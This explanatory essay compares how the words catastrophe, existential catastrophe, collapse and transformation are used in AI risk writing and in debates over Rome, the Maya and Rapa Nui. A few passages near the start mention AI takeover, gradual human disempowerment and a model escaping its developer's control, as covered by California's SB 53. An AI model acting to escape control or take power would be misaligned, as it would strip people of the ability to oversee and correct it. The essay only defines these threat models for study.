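# Catastrophe or Transformation? Defining Existential Outcomes from AI

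## What do catastrophe, existential catastrophe and transformation mean?

Historians, philosophers and researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe very large changes in human societies with the same few words, mainly catastrophe, collapse and transformation, but they define them differently. Historians have argued for half a century over whether the western Roman Empire fell or turned into something else. People who study AI now disagree in a similar way over which futures would be disasters for humanity and which would only be very different from the present.

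The last days of the western empire show the difficulty on a small scale. In AD 476 Odoacer, a commander of Germanic troops in Roman service, removed the last emperor in the West, a boy known as Augustulus, "little Augustus". An anonymous chronicler, translated in John C. Rolfe's edition of Ammianus Marcellinus' *Res Gestae* (1935), says Odoacer killed the boy's father, Orestes, and his uncle Paulus before deposing him. But he spared Augustulus, gave him an income of six thousand gold pieces and sent him to live with relatives in Campania, in southern Italy. According to ACOUP's *Rome*, a blog series by the historian Bret Devereaux, Augustulus lived out his life there in leisure on an estate. Most people in Italy went on speaking Latin and worshipping as Christians. Odoacer redistributed a third of the land, or perhaps only a third of the tax on it, and the rest stayed mostly with the local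 aristocrats.

That was plainly a catastrophe for Orestes, and the office of western emperor never recovered. But a tenant farmer who paid the same landlord in October as in August might have found it hard to name anything he had lost.

### The four terms

A global catastrophe is severe worldwide harm from which humanity may still recover. The term is deliberately loose. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković, who described it only as "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale".

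An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a lasting loss of most of the value the future could have held. This is a much stricter standard than catastrophe alone, but an existential catastrophe need not cause suffering at first. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers that day, but the child may have lost most of the lives it could have led. Ord argues that if civilisation could become much better, keeping it at its present level for ever would also be an existential catastrophe.

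Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Philosophers have proposed several exact definitions and disagree about borderline cases. Writers also confuse the catastrophe with the risk of it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in a model of pandemics, wrote of a one-in-ten-thousand "chance of causing an existential risk". Convergence Analysis reports that later reviewers found the phrase ambiguous, because it could mean that one in ten thousand pandemics would cause extinction or that only some would carry a risk of it. The second reading makes little sense, since any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction.

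Nobody can observe the value a future would have held, and a tyranny that looks permanent may fall after ten years, so philosophers often reason with expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of £5. One common meaning of "risk" uses the same arithmetic. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, multiplies a 1 per cent chance that a language model gives wrong medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000, for an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. Someone who reasons this way about humanity's future can call an event catastrophic on the day it happens, because it has made good futures much less likely, even if luck later reverses it.

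Collapse is a rapid, large and lasting loss of something a society had, but scholars disagree about what that something is. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo start with a collapsed house, which no longer provides shelter or a place to meet, is damaged throughout, and has to be rebuilt from the ground up. By analogy, they hold that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, which include at least water, food and security. Many other researchers use the word to mean a flattening of social hierarchies or the break-up of a government, which can happen while a society still feeds everyone.

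Transformation is deep change in which enough continues for the later society to count as a successor of the earlier one. For example, a daughter who turns her parents' bakery into a restaurant but keeps the premises, staff and name has transformed the business. A transformation can be good or bad. The definition doesn't specify how much has to continue, so anyone who uses the term needs a continuity criterion. This is a feature, such as population, language, institutions or values, whose persistence they will treat as showing that the society survived.

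### Saying what changed and saying whether it was bad

People use descriptive terms to report what changed, and evaluative terms to also judge whether the change was good or bad. For example, "the population halved" is descriptive and "catastrophe" is evaluative. "Collapse" causes confusion because it sounds like a description, but most listeners hear it as a judgement.

Collapse and catastrophe do not always occur together. If collapse means the break-up of a system of government, the European colonial empires collapsed in the mid-twentieth century, and Steel and colleagues observe that most people would celebrate this. Middleton (2013) notes in *That Old Devil Called Collapse* that Britain's empire was at its largest in 1920 and vanished within a lifetime without any apocalypse. Conversely, the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population but, as Middleton also notes, did not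 bring down states.

Whether an event is a transformation and whether it is a catastrophe are separate questions, and the answer to both can be yes. The Black Death was a catastrophe, even though Europe afterwards was recognisably the successor of Europe before it. Some futures that worry philosophers would be both catastrophes and transformations. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's example of a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel, and do not realise their mistake. Those people would have chosen a transformation that, in Ord's view, would also be an existential catastrophe.

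Greaves finds that premature extinction is the only purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe in use, and that it leaves out too many of the cases people fear. A descriptive definition also wouldn't end the dispute over values. Suppose two people disagree about whether it would be terrible for thinking, feeling machines to take humanity's place. If "existential catastrophe" just means that *Homo sapiens* has died out early, they can agree that this future contains one but disagree about how bad it is. If the term means an enormous loss of value, they can agree that any existential catastrophe would be terrible but disagree about whether this is one. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either kind of definition.

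### Events and processes

An event with a specific date can be the last step of a much longer process. In ACOUP's account of the Roman Empire's disintegration, the deposition of the boy emperor Augustulus in 476 ended a process that began with a Roman defeat at Adrianople in 378. The account describes a century of feuds among emperors, generals and allied kings who pulled the western provinces apart from within.

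Writers on AI have mostly pictured catastrophe as an event. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", and uses "decisive" for the familiar scenario in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys humanity or takes control. She contrasts this with an "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and lost jobs, interact over years and weaken institutions until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. That path still ends in an event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a scenario without one, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, and no single advance in AI need be responsible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these slower scenarios but still treats them as a new class,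 distinct from the older accounts of sudden takeover.

The distinction between an event and a process is not always sharp. Ord also writes that people alive now might "all but lock in" a climate disaster that arrives centuries later, and he dates the existential catastrophe to the point of no return, even if that point passes unnoticed. Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become practically impossible to reverse. Greaves adds that most of the harm of an existential catastrophe lies outside the event itself. People call the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami a catastrophe because of deaths that were part of it, but they call a permanent dictatorship an existential catastrophe because of all the centuries after the coup. Some losses have no date, such as humanity never founding a self-sufficient settlement on another planet, even though founding the first one would be an event.

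The idea of a point of no return helps only when a decline has one. Imagine a decline in which each year removes 3 per cent of the future's remaining expected value. No year stands out, but after fifty years about 78 per cent has gone, since 0.97^50 is roughly 0.22. Someone who checks each year for a catastrophic event will never find one, even though many philosophers would call the total loss existential.

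### Why the definition matters for AI

Lawmakers, companies and forecasters have each had to choose a threshold, and their choices differ widely. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), large AI developers must publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The incident must also be of a listed type:

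- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

Sixty deaths in one AI-assisted attack would meet the numerical test. Sixty deaths in sixty unrelated incidents would not.

OpenAI set a much higher threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* uses "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company also guards against many lesser harms, but it gives harms at this level its strictest attention. When it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

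Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how it is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The survey also asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

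All these thresholds are measured in deaths, injuries or money. Suppose people stay alive and reasonably well off, but AI systems come to run firms, ministries and most of the culture, and nobody can reverse this. California's law would not cover this outcome, because there is no incident. It would also fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm and involve none of the deaths that the forecasters count. It might still be an existential catastrophe if humanity lost most of what its future could have held, or it might be a transformation that later generations are glad of.

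### Four questions for any claimed collapse

Middleton attributes most confusion about ancient collapses to uncertainty about what is collapsing and what "collapse" means. He quotes the archaeologist Arthur Demarest, who thinks vagueness about what is collapsing (a state, a tradition or a whole civilisation) causes more disagreement than the evidence does. The person making the claim can remove much of the vagueness by answering four questions.

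- Which unit? Detroit lost a quarter of its population while the United States carried on. In 476 the western empire ended and the eastern one, ruled from Constantinople, did not.
- Which feature? The anthropologist Joseph Tainter means a loss of political complexity by collapse, and the geographer Jared Diamond mainly means a drastic loss of population. These can happen separately. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, wrote into its constitution in 2023, as Steel and colleagues relate, that losing its land to climate change would not end its existence. It thereby made legal statehood, and not territory, the test of its survival.
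- Over what time? Middleton calls "sudden" a weasel word, because archaeologists use it for changes that took decades or longer. A change that looks abrupt in a layer of broken pottery may have filled several working lives.
- Judged by whom? A colonial governor and a newly independent citizen could agree on every fact about the end of an empire and still disagree about whether it was a disaster.

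Whether a change looks like a catastrophe can also depend on who is judging it long afterward. Devereaux writes in ACOUP that with Rome "what you see depends very much on where you look". He finds that most historians of the ancient world, whose period ends in the fifth century, see a fall, while historians of the Middle Ages, whose period begins then, tend to see continuity.

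## Did the western Roman Empire collapse or transform?

The western empire broke up over about a century. In the 370s the Goths, under pressure from the Huns, asked for refuge inside the frontier, and the eastern emperor Valens let them in because he needed soldiers and farmers. Local officials mistreated them, they revolted, and in 378 they beat Valens' army at Adrianople, in the Balkans. After Theodosius I died in 395, no emperor ruled both halves of the empire again. In 408 the western emperor Honorius executed his leading general, Stilicho. Two years later Alaric, a Gothic king who had also held Roman commands, sacked Rome while trying to force Honorius to give him supplies and recognition. According to ACOUP, the feuding then got worse. Valentinian III killed Aetius, the general who had stopped Attila the Hun, in 454, and Aetius's supporters soon killed Valentinian. Majorian tried to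 reunite the West from 457 until 461, when the commander Ricimer killed him. By the time Odoacer sent Augustulus to Campania in 476, Visigoths, Burgundians, Franks and Vandals held much of the West.

Historians broadly agree on this sequence. They disagree about what drove it and about how much people lost by it.

### Two schools

In the late eighteenth century, Edward Gibbon treated the end of the western empire as a catastrophe, and his "decline and fall" became the standard account. The best-known break with it came in 1971, when the historian Peter Brown published *The World of Late Antiquity CE 150-750*, which treated those six centuries as a period in their own right, full of new beginnings. Brown wrote that students of the period are torn between mourning the ruins and cheering the "new growth" (quoted in The Daily Princetonian, 2017). Historians now call his approach "change and continuity".

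Brown never denied that the western empire ended, but he moved the event away from the centre of the story, as *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* (2007), a long review article in *The Medieval Review*, explains. He thought one could tell the religious and cultural history of the age "without invoking an intervening catastrophe". Part of the reason was geographical. Gibbon had despised Byzantium, the surviving empire ruled from Constantinople, and Brown (2011) credits decades of work on the eastern provinces with "a de-centering of Europe". The review article adds that historians had never been as united behind Gibbon as later writers suggest. Long before 1971, for example, Henri Pirenne had rejected the idea that the political break-up of the fifth century ended antiquity.

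The medievalist Walter Goffart asked how the newcomers came to live on Roman land. In 1844 Ernst Theodor Gaupp had noticed that the sources, oddly, describe Roman officials directing the settlements, with little sign of upheaval among the great landowners. Gaupp explained this by billeting, the Roman practice of quartering soldiers on householders. Goffart argued in 1980 that billeting could not have become permanent, and that the authorities instead assigned the settlers a share of the imperial taxes. On this model, a landowner in Gaul kept his estate and went on paying tax, but some of the money now supported Goths. The same dispute includes the question of whether Odoacer redistributed a third of Italy's land or a third of the tax on it.

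Critics reply that the legal forms disguised seizure. Goffart himself warned readers not to idealize his model, since it describes a way of paying an army. But the sources present the Gothic settlement in southern Gaul, around 418, as the imperial government's own initiative, which is hard to reconcile with an account of invasion alone.

The third influence was a European Science Foundation project called the Transformation of the Roman World, which the International Medieval Congress dates to 1992–1998. It brought together scholars from across Europe to study the centuries between Rome and the medieval kingdoms, and its book series, *The transformation of the Roman world* (1997–2004), ran to fourteen volumes. Several contributors argued that peoples such as the Goths had no fixed ethnic identity, and that leaders held their followings together with stories of common descent. *Rome's Fall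 and Europe's Rise* considers this idea incompatible with Goffart's, though readers often group the two together, because Goffart doubted that ethnic identity had driven events at all. Bryan Ward-Perkins, a prominent member of the project, did not think the change had been gentle.

In 2005 Ward-Perkins and Peter Heather, colleagues at Oxford, each published a book defending the older view that the empire collapsed. Heather focuses on power, and argues that the Huns pushed large barbarian groups into Roman territory from the late fourth century onwards. These groups defeated Roman armies and took over provinces, which stopped paying tax, and the poorer government could afford fewer soldiers to recover them. Great landowners had supported the empire because it protected their property. When it no longer could, they made terms with the nearest king. The weakest part of this account is the role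 of the Huns. *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* objects that no written source shows them as a major force before the 440s, and that modern figures for the size of barbarian groups are guesswork.

Ward-Perkins, an archaeologist by background, has more to say about consequences. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, he contends that the fall threw the people of the West back to a standard of living typical of prehistoric times. In *The Fall of Rome*, a dialogue for their publisher's blog, he and Heather both insist that the effects were huge. Ward-Perkins also objects there to the other school's vocabulary, and argues that calling every dramatic change a "transformation" flattens history and hides how often things have gone terribly wrong.

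This debate combines two questions. The first is whether the empire ended by invasion or through deals and civil wars among people inside it. The second is what life was like afterwards. A historian can take one side on the first and the opposite side on the second. In ACOUP, Bret Devereaux blames Roman infighting far more than invaders, but he thinks the results were dreadful. Even if Goffart were right about every settlement treaty, we would need other evidence to know how people lived afterwards, such as how many cooking pots a Gallic household owned in 550.

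### Words and institutions

Devereaux sorts the evidence into words, institutions and things, and finds a different answer in each.

Language, religion and law all provide evidence for continuity. Outside Britain, the newcomers in the West learned Latin, which is why people in Spain, France, Italy and Portugal speak languages descended from it. Many Goths and others arrived as Christians whom the Roman church considered heretical, but by the end of the sixth century nearly all the new kingdoms had adopted the official creed. By then the Roman and barbarian aristocracies in Gaul had merged. The emperor Theodosius II issued a compilation of Roman law in 439, and the Visigothic king Alaric II reissued it in 506 as part of the law of his kingdom.

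This is good evidence that no foreign population replaced the Romans of Gaul, Spain or Italy, but it is weak evidence of how well they lived, because people could go hungry and still speak Latin and go to church. Most of the surviving texts also come from bishops, monks and aristocrats, who had unusual reasons to preserve the old culture and the means to do so.

Heather thinks some of this continuity is shallower than it looks. Under the empire, ambitious families paid for an education in a particular kind of Latin because the bureaucracy had jobs for people who knew it. That pattern of schooling disappeared once the jobs did. He makes a similar point about the church, which kept its name and creed but changed fundamentally. Its authority structures had grown up around the Roman state, and he cannot imagine the monarchical papacy of the Middle Ages arising under powerful western emperors.

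Roman political institutions partly survived. The kings who took over the western provinces inherited Roman traditions and needed literate Romans to run their administrations. Odoacer struck gold coins in the name of Zeno, the emperor in Constantinople. But Devereaux judges the new states far weaker, with smaller armies and fewer public buildings. The Romans had built whole cities from nothing across Gaul and Spain, and no western state could have done that again until the High Middle Ages. The church flourished, but most of the old urban culture around it disappeared.

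How much this matters depends partly on what one thinks the empire was for. If its purpose was to keep the Mediterranean under one government, it failed completely in the West. Goffart describes its basic project as defending territory in the interests of great landowners, and the new kingdoms continued that project.

The eastern empire lasted until 1453, and in the 530s Justinian's lawyers completed the largest collection of Roman law ever made. Devereaux counts this survival as evidence for continuity in every part of the debate. Heather counters that Byzantium was one more successor state. *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* finds this debatable for the period before the Islamic conquests, when Constantinople ruled a rich and growing stretch of the eastern and southern Mediterranean. The East's survival does mean that "the Roman Empire" did not end in 476, but it doesn't show that Gaul escaped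 collapse.

### Things

Most of the case for collapse rests on objects, and each kind of object can mislead.

Pottery is the most plentiful evidence. Workshops at La Graufesenque, in southern France, sent tableware to Scotland, Libya and the Atlantic coast of Portugal, and some imported pottery reached ordinary households. Ward-Perkins argues that this trade made life more comfortable well below the elite, and that the end of the empire dismantled it. But pots survive when almost everything else rots. The historian Moses Finley complained in 1965 about "the indestructibility of pots", which tempts archaeologists to read too much into them. In the second century, merchants began shipping wine and oil in wooden barrels instead of clay jars. This made their cargoes much harder to find on the seabed, so trade seems to shrink when it may only have changed containers. The archaeologist Andrew Wilson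 avoided this problem by counting only wrecks with cargoes of stone. The number of these wrecks stays near its first-century level until about 400 and then drops. In the eastern Mediterranean, the number of wrecks of all kinds dips modestly in the fourth and fifth centuries, recovers in the sixth and falls more sharply after 650.

Building followed a similar course. Dated timbers from western Germany show a boom under the early emperors and a slump afterwards. Construction there was recovering by about 500, but was still at less than half its level in the year 100. Almost no new public buildings went up in the West after 450. But early medieval people built mainly in wood and thatch, which leave little behind, so archaeologists miss many of their houses. Some scholars have also argued that elites stopped building in stone because they preferred to display their status in other ways. Ward-Perkins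 thinks that any such choice was an attempt to make the best of bad circumstances.

Evidence of Roman minting survives in the coins and in the pollution from making them. According to Chemistry World, archaeologists find no new coinage in south-east Britain after 402. This dates the end of the supply of new coins, though people could have kept using old ones. Smelting silver ore also releases lead into the air, and some of it settles on the Greenland ice sheet, where scientists can measure it layer by layer. Lead levels in the ice rose greatly under the early empire and later fell. Devereaux treats this lead as a fairly direct measure of how much money the Romans were minting from newly mined silver.

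Lead pollution, though, is a gauge of metalworking, and only a rough one. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* (Longman, Ersek and Veres, 2020) found large differences between regions and suggests that recycling old metal may pollute about as much as smelting new ore. The dates also make it hard to use lead to measure the fall of Rome. *Quantitative assessment of Pb sources in isotopic mixtures* analyses an Iberian deposit in which the human share of the lead levelled off at about 90 per cent between 100 BC and AD 150. That plateau ended more than three centuries before Odoacer's coup.

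Animal bones are more direct evidence of how well people ate. Ward-Perkins reports that the average cow stood 115.5 centimetres tall in the pre-Roman Iron Age, 120 under the Romans and 112 in the early Middle Ages. Devereaux infers that farmers underfed valuable animals because they were short of food themselves. The number of bones found in Italy follows a similar pattern. It peaks around AD 50, reaches a second, lower peak in the fourth and early fifth centuries, and falls almost to nothing by 650, most steeply between 450 and 550. However, cattle height also depends on breeding, and human height doesn't fit the pattern. A larger study in 2019 found that people under the empire became shorter as the population rose and taller as it fell.

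Population is the hardest to measure. Archaeologists date pottery they find scattered in fields. In much of the West, the number of inhabited sites falls from the late third or fourth century, often by half or more, and by three quarters in one survey near Rome. Some of this drop is an illusion, since a village with wooden houses and few pots is harder to spot than a villa. Devereaux thinks the drop is too large and consistent for this to explain all of it. He also reproduces the historian Bruce Frier's estimates of how long each region took to regain its Roman population.

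| Region | Estimated population in AD 164 | Regained by about |
|---|---|---|
| Danube region | 4.0 million | 1100 |
| Gaul and Germany | 9.0 million | 1200 |
| Iberian Peninsula | 7.5 million | 1200 |
| Italy | 7.6 million | 1250 |
| Greece | 3.0 million | 1650 |
| Anatolia | 9.2 million | 1875 |

The East's population declined later and more slowly than the West's, but it had been much denser to begin with, so its earlier level took longer to match. The later date in this table therefore doesn't mean that the East suffered more. The dates also don't show how far a population fell, because it can fall moderately and then stay at the lower level for centuries.

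Devereaux explains how that could happen without anyone losing land or forgetting how to farm. Under the empire, a district in southern Spain could specialise in olives because ships reliably brought grain from elsewhere. Each region grew what suited it, and farmers invested the surplus in draught animals, manure and presses. Once trade became unreliable, farmers had to grow a bit of everything to be safe, including grain on land better suited to olives. Output per person fell, children died of malnutrition and related disease, and the population settled at a size the less productive system could feed.

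The measures are persuasive together because they have different faults. A switch to barrels cannot explain why cattle got smaller, and a switch to thatched roofs cannot explain why less lead reached Greenland's ice. But several of the measures begin to fall well before Adrianople. They generally peak in the first and second centuries, drop seriously in the third, stay at a lower level in the fourth and fall steeply in the fifth. Anyone who compares 550 with 150 will therefore attribute earlier losses to the fifth century. Comparing 550 with 350 is fairer, and the case for a real collapse in the West is still strong on that comparison.

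### A sediment core from Yorkshire

Britain has usually been the strongest example for those who argue that the empire collapsed. Latin died out as an everyday language there, the towns failed early, and Devereaux calls it by far the worst-hit part of the empire in the immediate aftermath. So the evidence of post-Roman industry that turned up in Yorkshire in 2025 attracted considerable attention.

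Aldborough stands on the site of Isurium Brigantum, the Roman administrative centre for the Brigantes of northern England. It lies at the edge of the Yorkshire Dales, one of Europe's largest lead-producing regions for sixteen centuries. Excavators had already found a large, coal-burning Roman ironworking complex at Aldborough. For *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (2025), Loveluck, Millett and colleagues took a core of silt nearly six metres long from an old channel of the River Ure, 500 metres from the town. Floods had laid down thin layers of silt there year after year, and metal pollution from nearby furnaces had settled on them.

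The team sampled the upper part of the core in two-centimetre slices and measured 56 elements in each. They divided the amounts of lead, silver and iron by the amount of titanium, which comes from natural dust, so that a dusty decade would not be mistaken for an industrial boom. They dated the core using radiocarbon, the changing mix of pollen, and luminescence, which measures when buried sediment last saw daylight.

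They then checked the method against written records from 1100 to 1700, and the core matches them well. Lead pollution falls in the late 1530s, when Henry VIII closed the monasteries and salvaged lead flooded the market, and iron falls around 1351, just after the Black Death. Because of this match, Loveluck and colleagues felt able to interpret the earlier layers, for which no such records exist.

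Roman administration in Britain ended around 410. The core shows that iron production declined only slightly in the early to mid-fifth century, then rose continuously until the middle of the sixth. Lead, already low in the late fourth century, fell a little further and then rose gently from the mid-fifth century to the mid-sixth. Smiths seem to have kept choosing ores and burning coal as the Romans had. The break came in the second half of the sixth century, when every metal fell and copper, zinc and silver reached their lowest levels in 1,500 years. Production recovered in the early seventh century, and by about 900 iron pollution was more than double its later medieval level.

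Nobody knows what caused the crash. The University of Cambridge's account suggests waves of disease. DNA from Edix Hill cemetery in Cambridgeshire shows that bubonic plague was killing people in eastern England from the 540s, which fits the timing, but nobody has found plague victims at Aldborough.

The dating is the main weakness. The margin of error is wide for everything before about 1100, and the team removed one radiocarbon sample from their model because its result was so far out of line. That sample came from 1.02 metres down, almost exactly the depth at which the model places the sixth-century turning point. The silt also built up very slowly, so the period from the mid-fourth to the early or mid-sixth century takes up only about nine centimetres, or four or five slices averaging around forty years each. Loveluck and colleagues therefore claim confidence only in trends that last several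 decades. The continued production and the later crash are long enough to qualify, but a stoppage of ten or fifteen years around 410 could easily go undetected within a single slice.

*Britain's economy did not collapse after the Romans left* (2025), a news item from Antiquity, the journal that published the study, generalises from one river channel in Yorkshire to the whole of Britain. The paper itself argues only for "islands" of surviving metalworkers. One busy town is enough to refute the idea that all industry stopped, but it can't show what was typical. The team chose Aldborough because it was a metal-producing centre with ore close by, and most British communities had neither furnaces nor ore. The older evidence for collapse comes largely from the south-east, where new coins, the Roman pottery industries and grand buildings all disappeared. Both accounts could be true, since people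 might have made plenty of iron in the north while potters in the south went out of business. Iron in a riverbed also doesn't show whether the people who made it still had pottery.

A second region has since produced evidence, but for a later date. *Medieval Teeth Reveal Toxic Legacy of Lead Mining in England* (2026) reports on another study led by Loveluck, which examined fifteen medieval people buried in the Peak District in Derbyshire. Tooth enamel retains lead absorbed as it forms in childhood, and fourteen of the fifteen had more than ten parts per million in theirs. The burials give the first securely dated sign that lead production there had resumed by the mid-seventh century. It is still unclear whether production had stopped in 410, in 550 or at some other time, because later miners re-smelted the old waste and destroyed most of the traces.

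### Why the schools disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because scholars study different regions and subjects. *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* observes that the defenders of Late Antiquity tend to work on the East and on religion and literature, while their critics tend to work on the West and its economy. A scholar of sixth-century Syria sees busy villages and new churches, while an archaeologist working on Britain in the same century may struggle to find any buildings. Ward-Perkins noticed that a major 1999 reference work on Late Antiquity, co-edited by Brown, almost left out the West, and he took this as an unintended admission that something there had ended.

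Historians' training also affects how they see Rome's fall. Ancient historians have so few texts that they have had to become experts in interpreting archaeology, and Devereaux says that when the two conflict they nearly always trust the objects. For example, if an author claims that nobody buys Gallic wine but the rubbish heaps are full of Gallic wine jars, they conclude that the author is wrong. Historians trained in medieval history have more texts and often rely less on excavation. Politics also has an influence. Wood (2019) argues in *Debating the Fall of Rome* that views of the fall have consistently reflected the political worries of the writer's own time.

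The two sides also value different things. Brown's admirers write about saints, monasteries and new kinds of belief, all of which flourished in the fifth and sixth centuries. Ward-Perkins cares about what he calls comfort, and he admits that his outlook is secular. More evidence won't settle whether religious life or comfort matters more.

Brown and Devereaux also disagree about how rich the Romans had been in the first place. Brown accepts that western Europe was very poor in the sixth and seventh centuries, but he infers that historians had exaggerated its earlier wealth, and that "there had never been a commercial unity to be destroyed". If he is right, the economy declined less than historians had thought, because it had never been very rich. Devereaux replies that evidence from shipwrecks, bones and pottery has since overturned this old picture of the Roman economy. The archaeology seems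 to support him, at least for the Mediterranean provinces.

The two schools agree on much. Ward-Perkins concedes that the invaders came in groups small enough to leave the locals plenty of land. Both sides accept that Latin and Christianity survived in most of the West, that Constantinople went on ruling an empire, and that Britain fared unusually badly. They still dispute how far invaders were to blame, how much of the economic decline came before 400, and whether "the end of civilization" is a fair description of a world in which people still copied Cicero and Vergil. Devereaux rejects both that phrase and the claim that nothing of value was lost. His position, that the western state and economy collapsed while the culture survived by changing, fits the evidence best.

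## What do the Maya, Rapa Nui and Mexican cases add?

In Roman Gaul the state, the economy and the population all shrank within a few centuries of each other, so it is hard to say which loss justifies the word "collapse". Elsewhere these losses did not all occur together. Maya cities lost their kings, but nobody knows how many of their people died and how many moved away. Rapa Nui (Easter Island) probably never had its famous population crash, but it had a worse one two centuries after the supposed date. In central Mexico most of the population died after the Spanish conquest, but local governments kept working.

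### The Classic Maya

The Classic Maya never had a single empire. Dozens of cities in what is now southern Mexico, Guatemala and Belize each had a king who claimed divine standing and recorded his deeds on dated stone slabs. From about 800, cities across the southern lowlands stopped putting up these monuments and lost many of their inhabitants. James, Carolin and colleagues note in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (2025) that the practice of putting up dated monuments had ended throughout the region by 998.

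*What is societal collapse?* (Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes a dispute over whether Maya society collapsed. Scholars who say it did usually cite the loss of population, and blame drought and worn-out soil. Their opponents reply that only a class of warring divine kings collapsed, and that Maya society adapted. Both sides agree that the kings lost most of their power. The paper defines collapse by unmet basic needs, so its answer depends on why the cities emptied. Under that definition, society collapsed if people starved, fell ill or died in wars, but adapted if they left for somewhere better.

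In 2018 Marcello Canuto and colleagues published airborne laser scans of more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest in northern Guatemala. They counted some 61,000 ancient buildings and estimated that 7 to 11 million people had lived in the central lowlands between 650 and 800. What happened to them varied from place to place. According to *Conceptualizing socio‐hydrological drought processes*, the great cities of Tikal and Calakmul emptied quickly, but people went on living at Barton Ramie, in Belize, and even flourished. The same paper models how a Maya population might have responded to a drought around 830. In one scenario the population falls by 80 per cent, and in another it falls less and recovers sooner. These results show only that drought could have emptied a city.

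It is also hard to tell whether people died or left, because an empty house looks the same either way. *Northeast Yucatan hurricane activity during the Maya Classic and Postclassic periods* points out that northern cities flourished as southern ones emptied. Some of the missing southerners may have moved there, but the growth of the northern cities doesn't show where their new residents came from.

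The north's success is hard to explain by drought alone, since the north was the drier region. Today the north-west of the peninsula gets 300 to 600 millimetres of rain a year and the south-east 1,200 to 1,600. James and colleagues therefore wanted a rainfall record precise enough to compare with the history of individual cities, and found one in a stalagmite from a cave in north-western Yucatán. It had grown by about a millimetre a year in visible layers. Rain in wet seasons contains less of a heavy form of oxygen, so a layer in which that form stays unusually common indicates a failed wet season. The team took about twelve samples from each layer so they could distinguish each year's rains.

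James and colleagues found eight droughts of three years or more between 871 and 1021. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, while no drought in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted longer than ten. Droughts on this scale could kill. James and colleagues cite estimates that famines after crop failures in the colonial period cost the Maya of Yucatán 20 to 50 per cent of their population. But the colonial Maya also lived under Spanish rule and with European diseases, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of drought alone.

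The drought dates fit some cities better than others. At Uxmal, the capital of the hilly Puuc region, the surviving inscriptions date only from 895 to 907. Three droughts struck at about that time, in 893–897, 899–905 and 912–916. James and colleagues suggest that these droughts destabilised the political system, although good water storage sustained the city after the carving stopped. Chichén Itzá declined at a different point relative to the droughts. The stalagmite's dates could be off by six years either way, which is longer than some of the droughts, so nobody can use them to show that a particular king fell in a dry year.

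The record also starts too late to explain the first losses in the south. The best evidence on those losses is a stalagmite from Belize. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* reports severe drought there between 700 and 800, and rains that became harder to predict from year to year. Unpredictable rain hurts farmers even when the yearly total is adequate. Maya farmers burned their fields in the dry season and planted just before the rains, so a farmer who expected rain in May and got it in July could lose the crop.

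Divine kingship and the city of Tikal both collapsed by almost any definition. Archaeologists don't yet know how many people died in the southern lowlands, so they can't say whether a whole society collapsed there. Maya civilisation in the broadest sense did not end. The Spanish took the last independent Maya kingdom only in 1697, and several million people speak Mayan languages today. The dates on royal monuments are a poor guide to how far the collapse spread, because they record what happened to kings, not to farming villages that never put up monuments.

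### Rapa Nui

Polynesian settlers had reached Rapa Nui by about 1250. Over the next few centuries they carved hundreds of giant stone statues called moai, and the island lost its palm forest. Jared Diamond made the island famous as a warning in his book *Collapse*. Big Think quotes his verdict that no society more clearly "destroyed itself by overexploiting its own resources". In this account, often called "ecocide", a population of about 15,000 cut down the trees, which led to famine, war and cannibalism, and most of the population died in the 1600s.

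Europeans reached Rapa Nui in 1722, and visitors that century put the population at between 1,500 and 3,000. If 15,000 people had once lived there, the population had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent. But nobody had counted the earlier population, and if the island had never held more than a few thousand people, the visitors saw its normal population.

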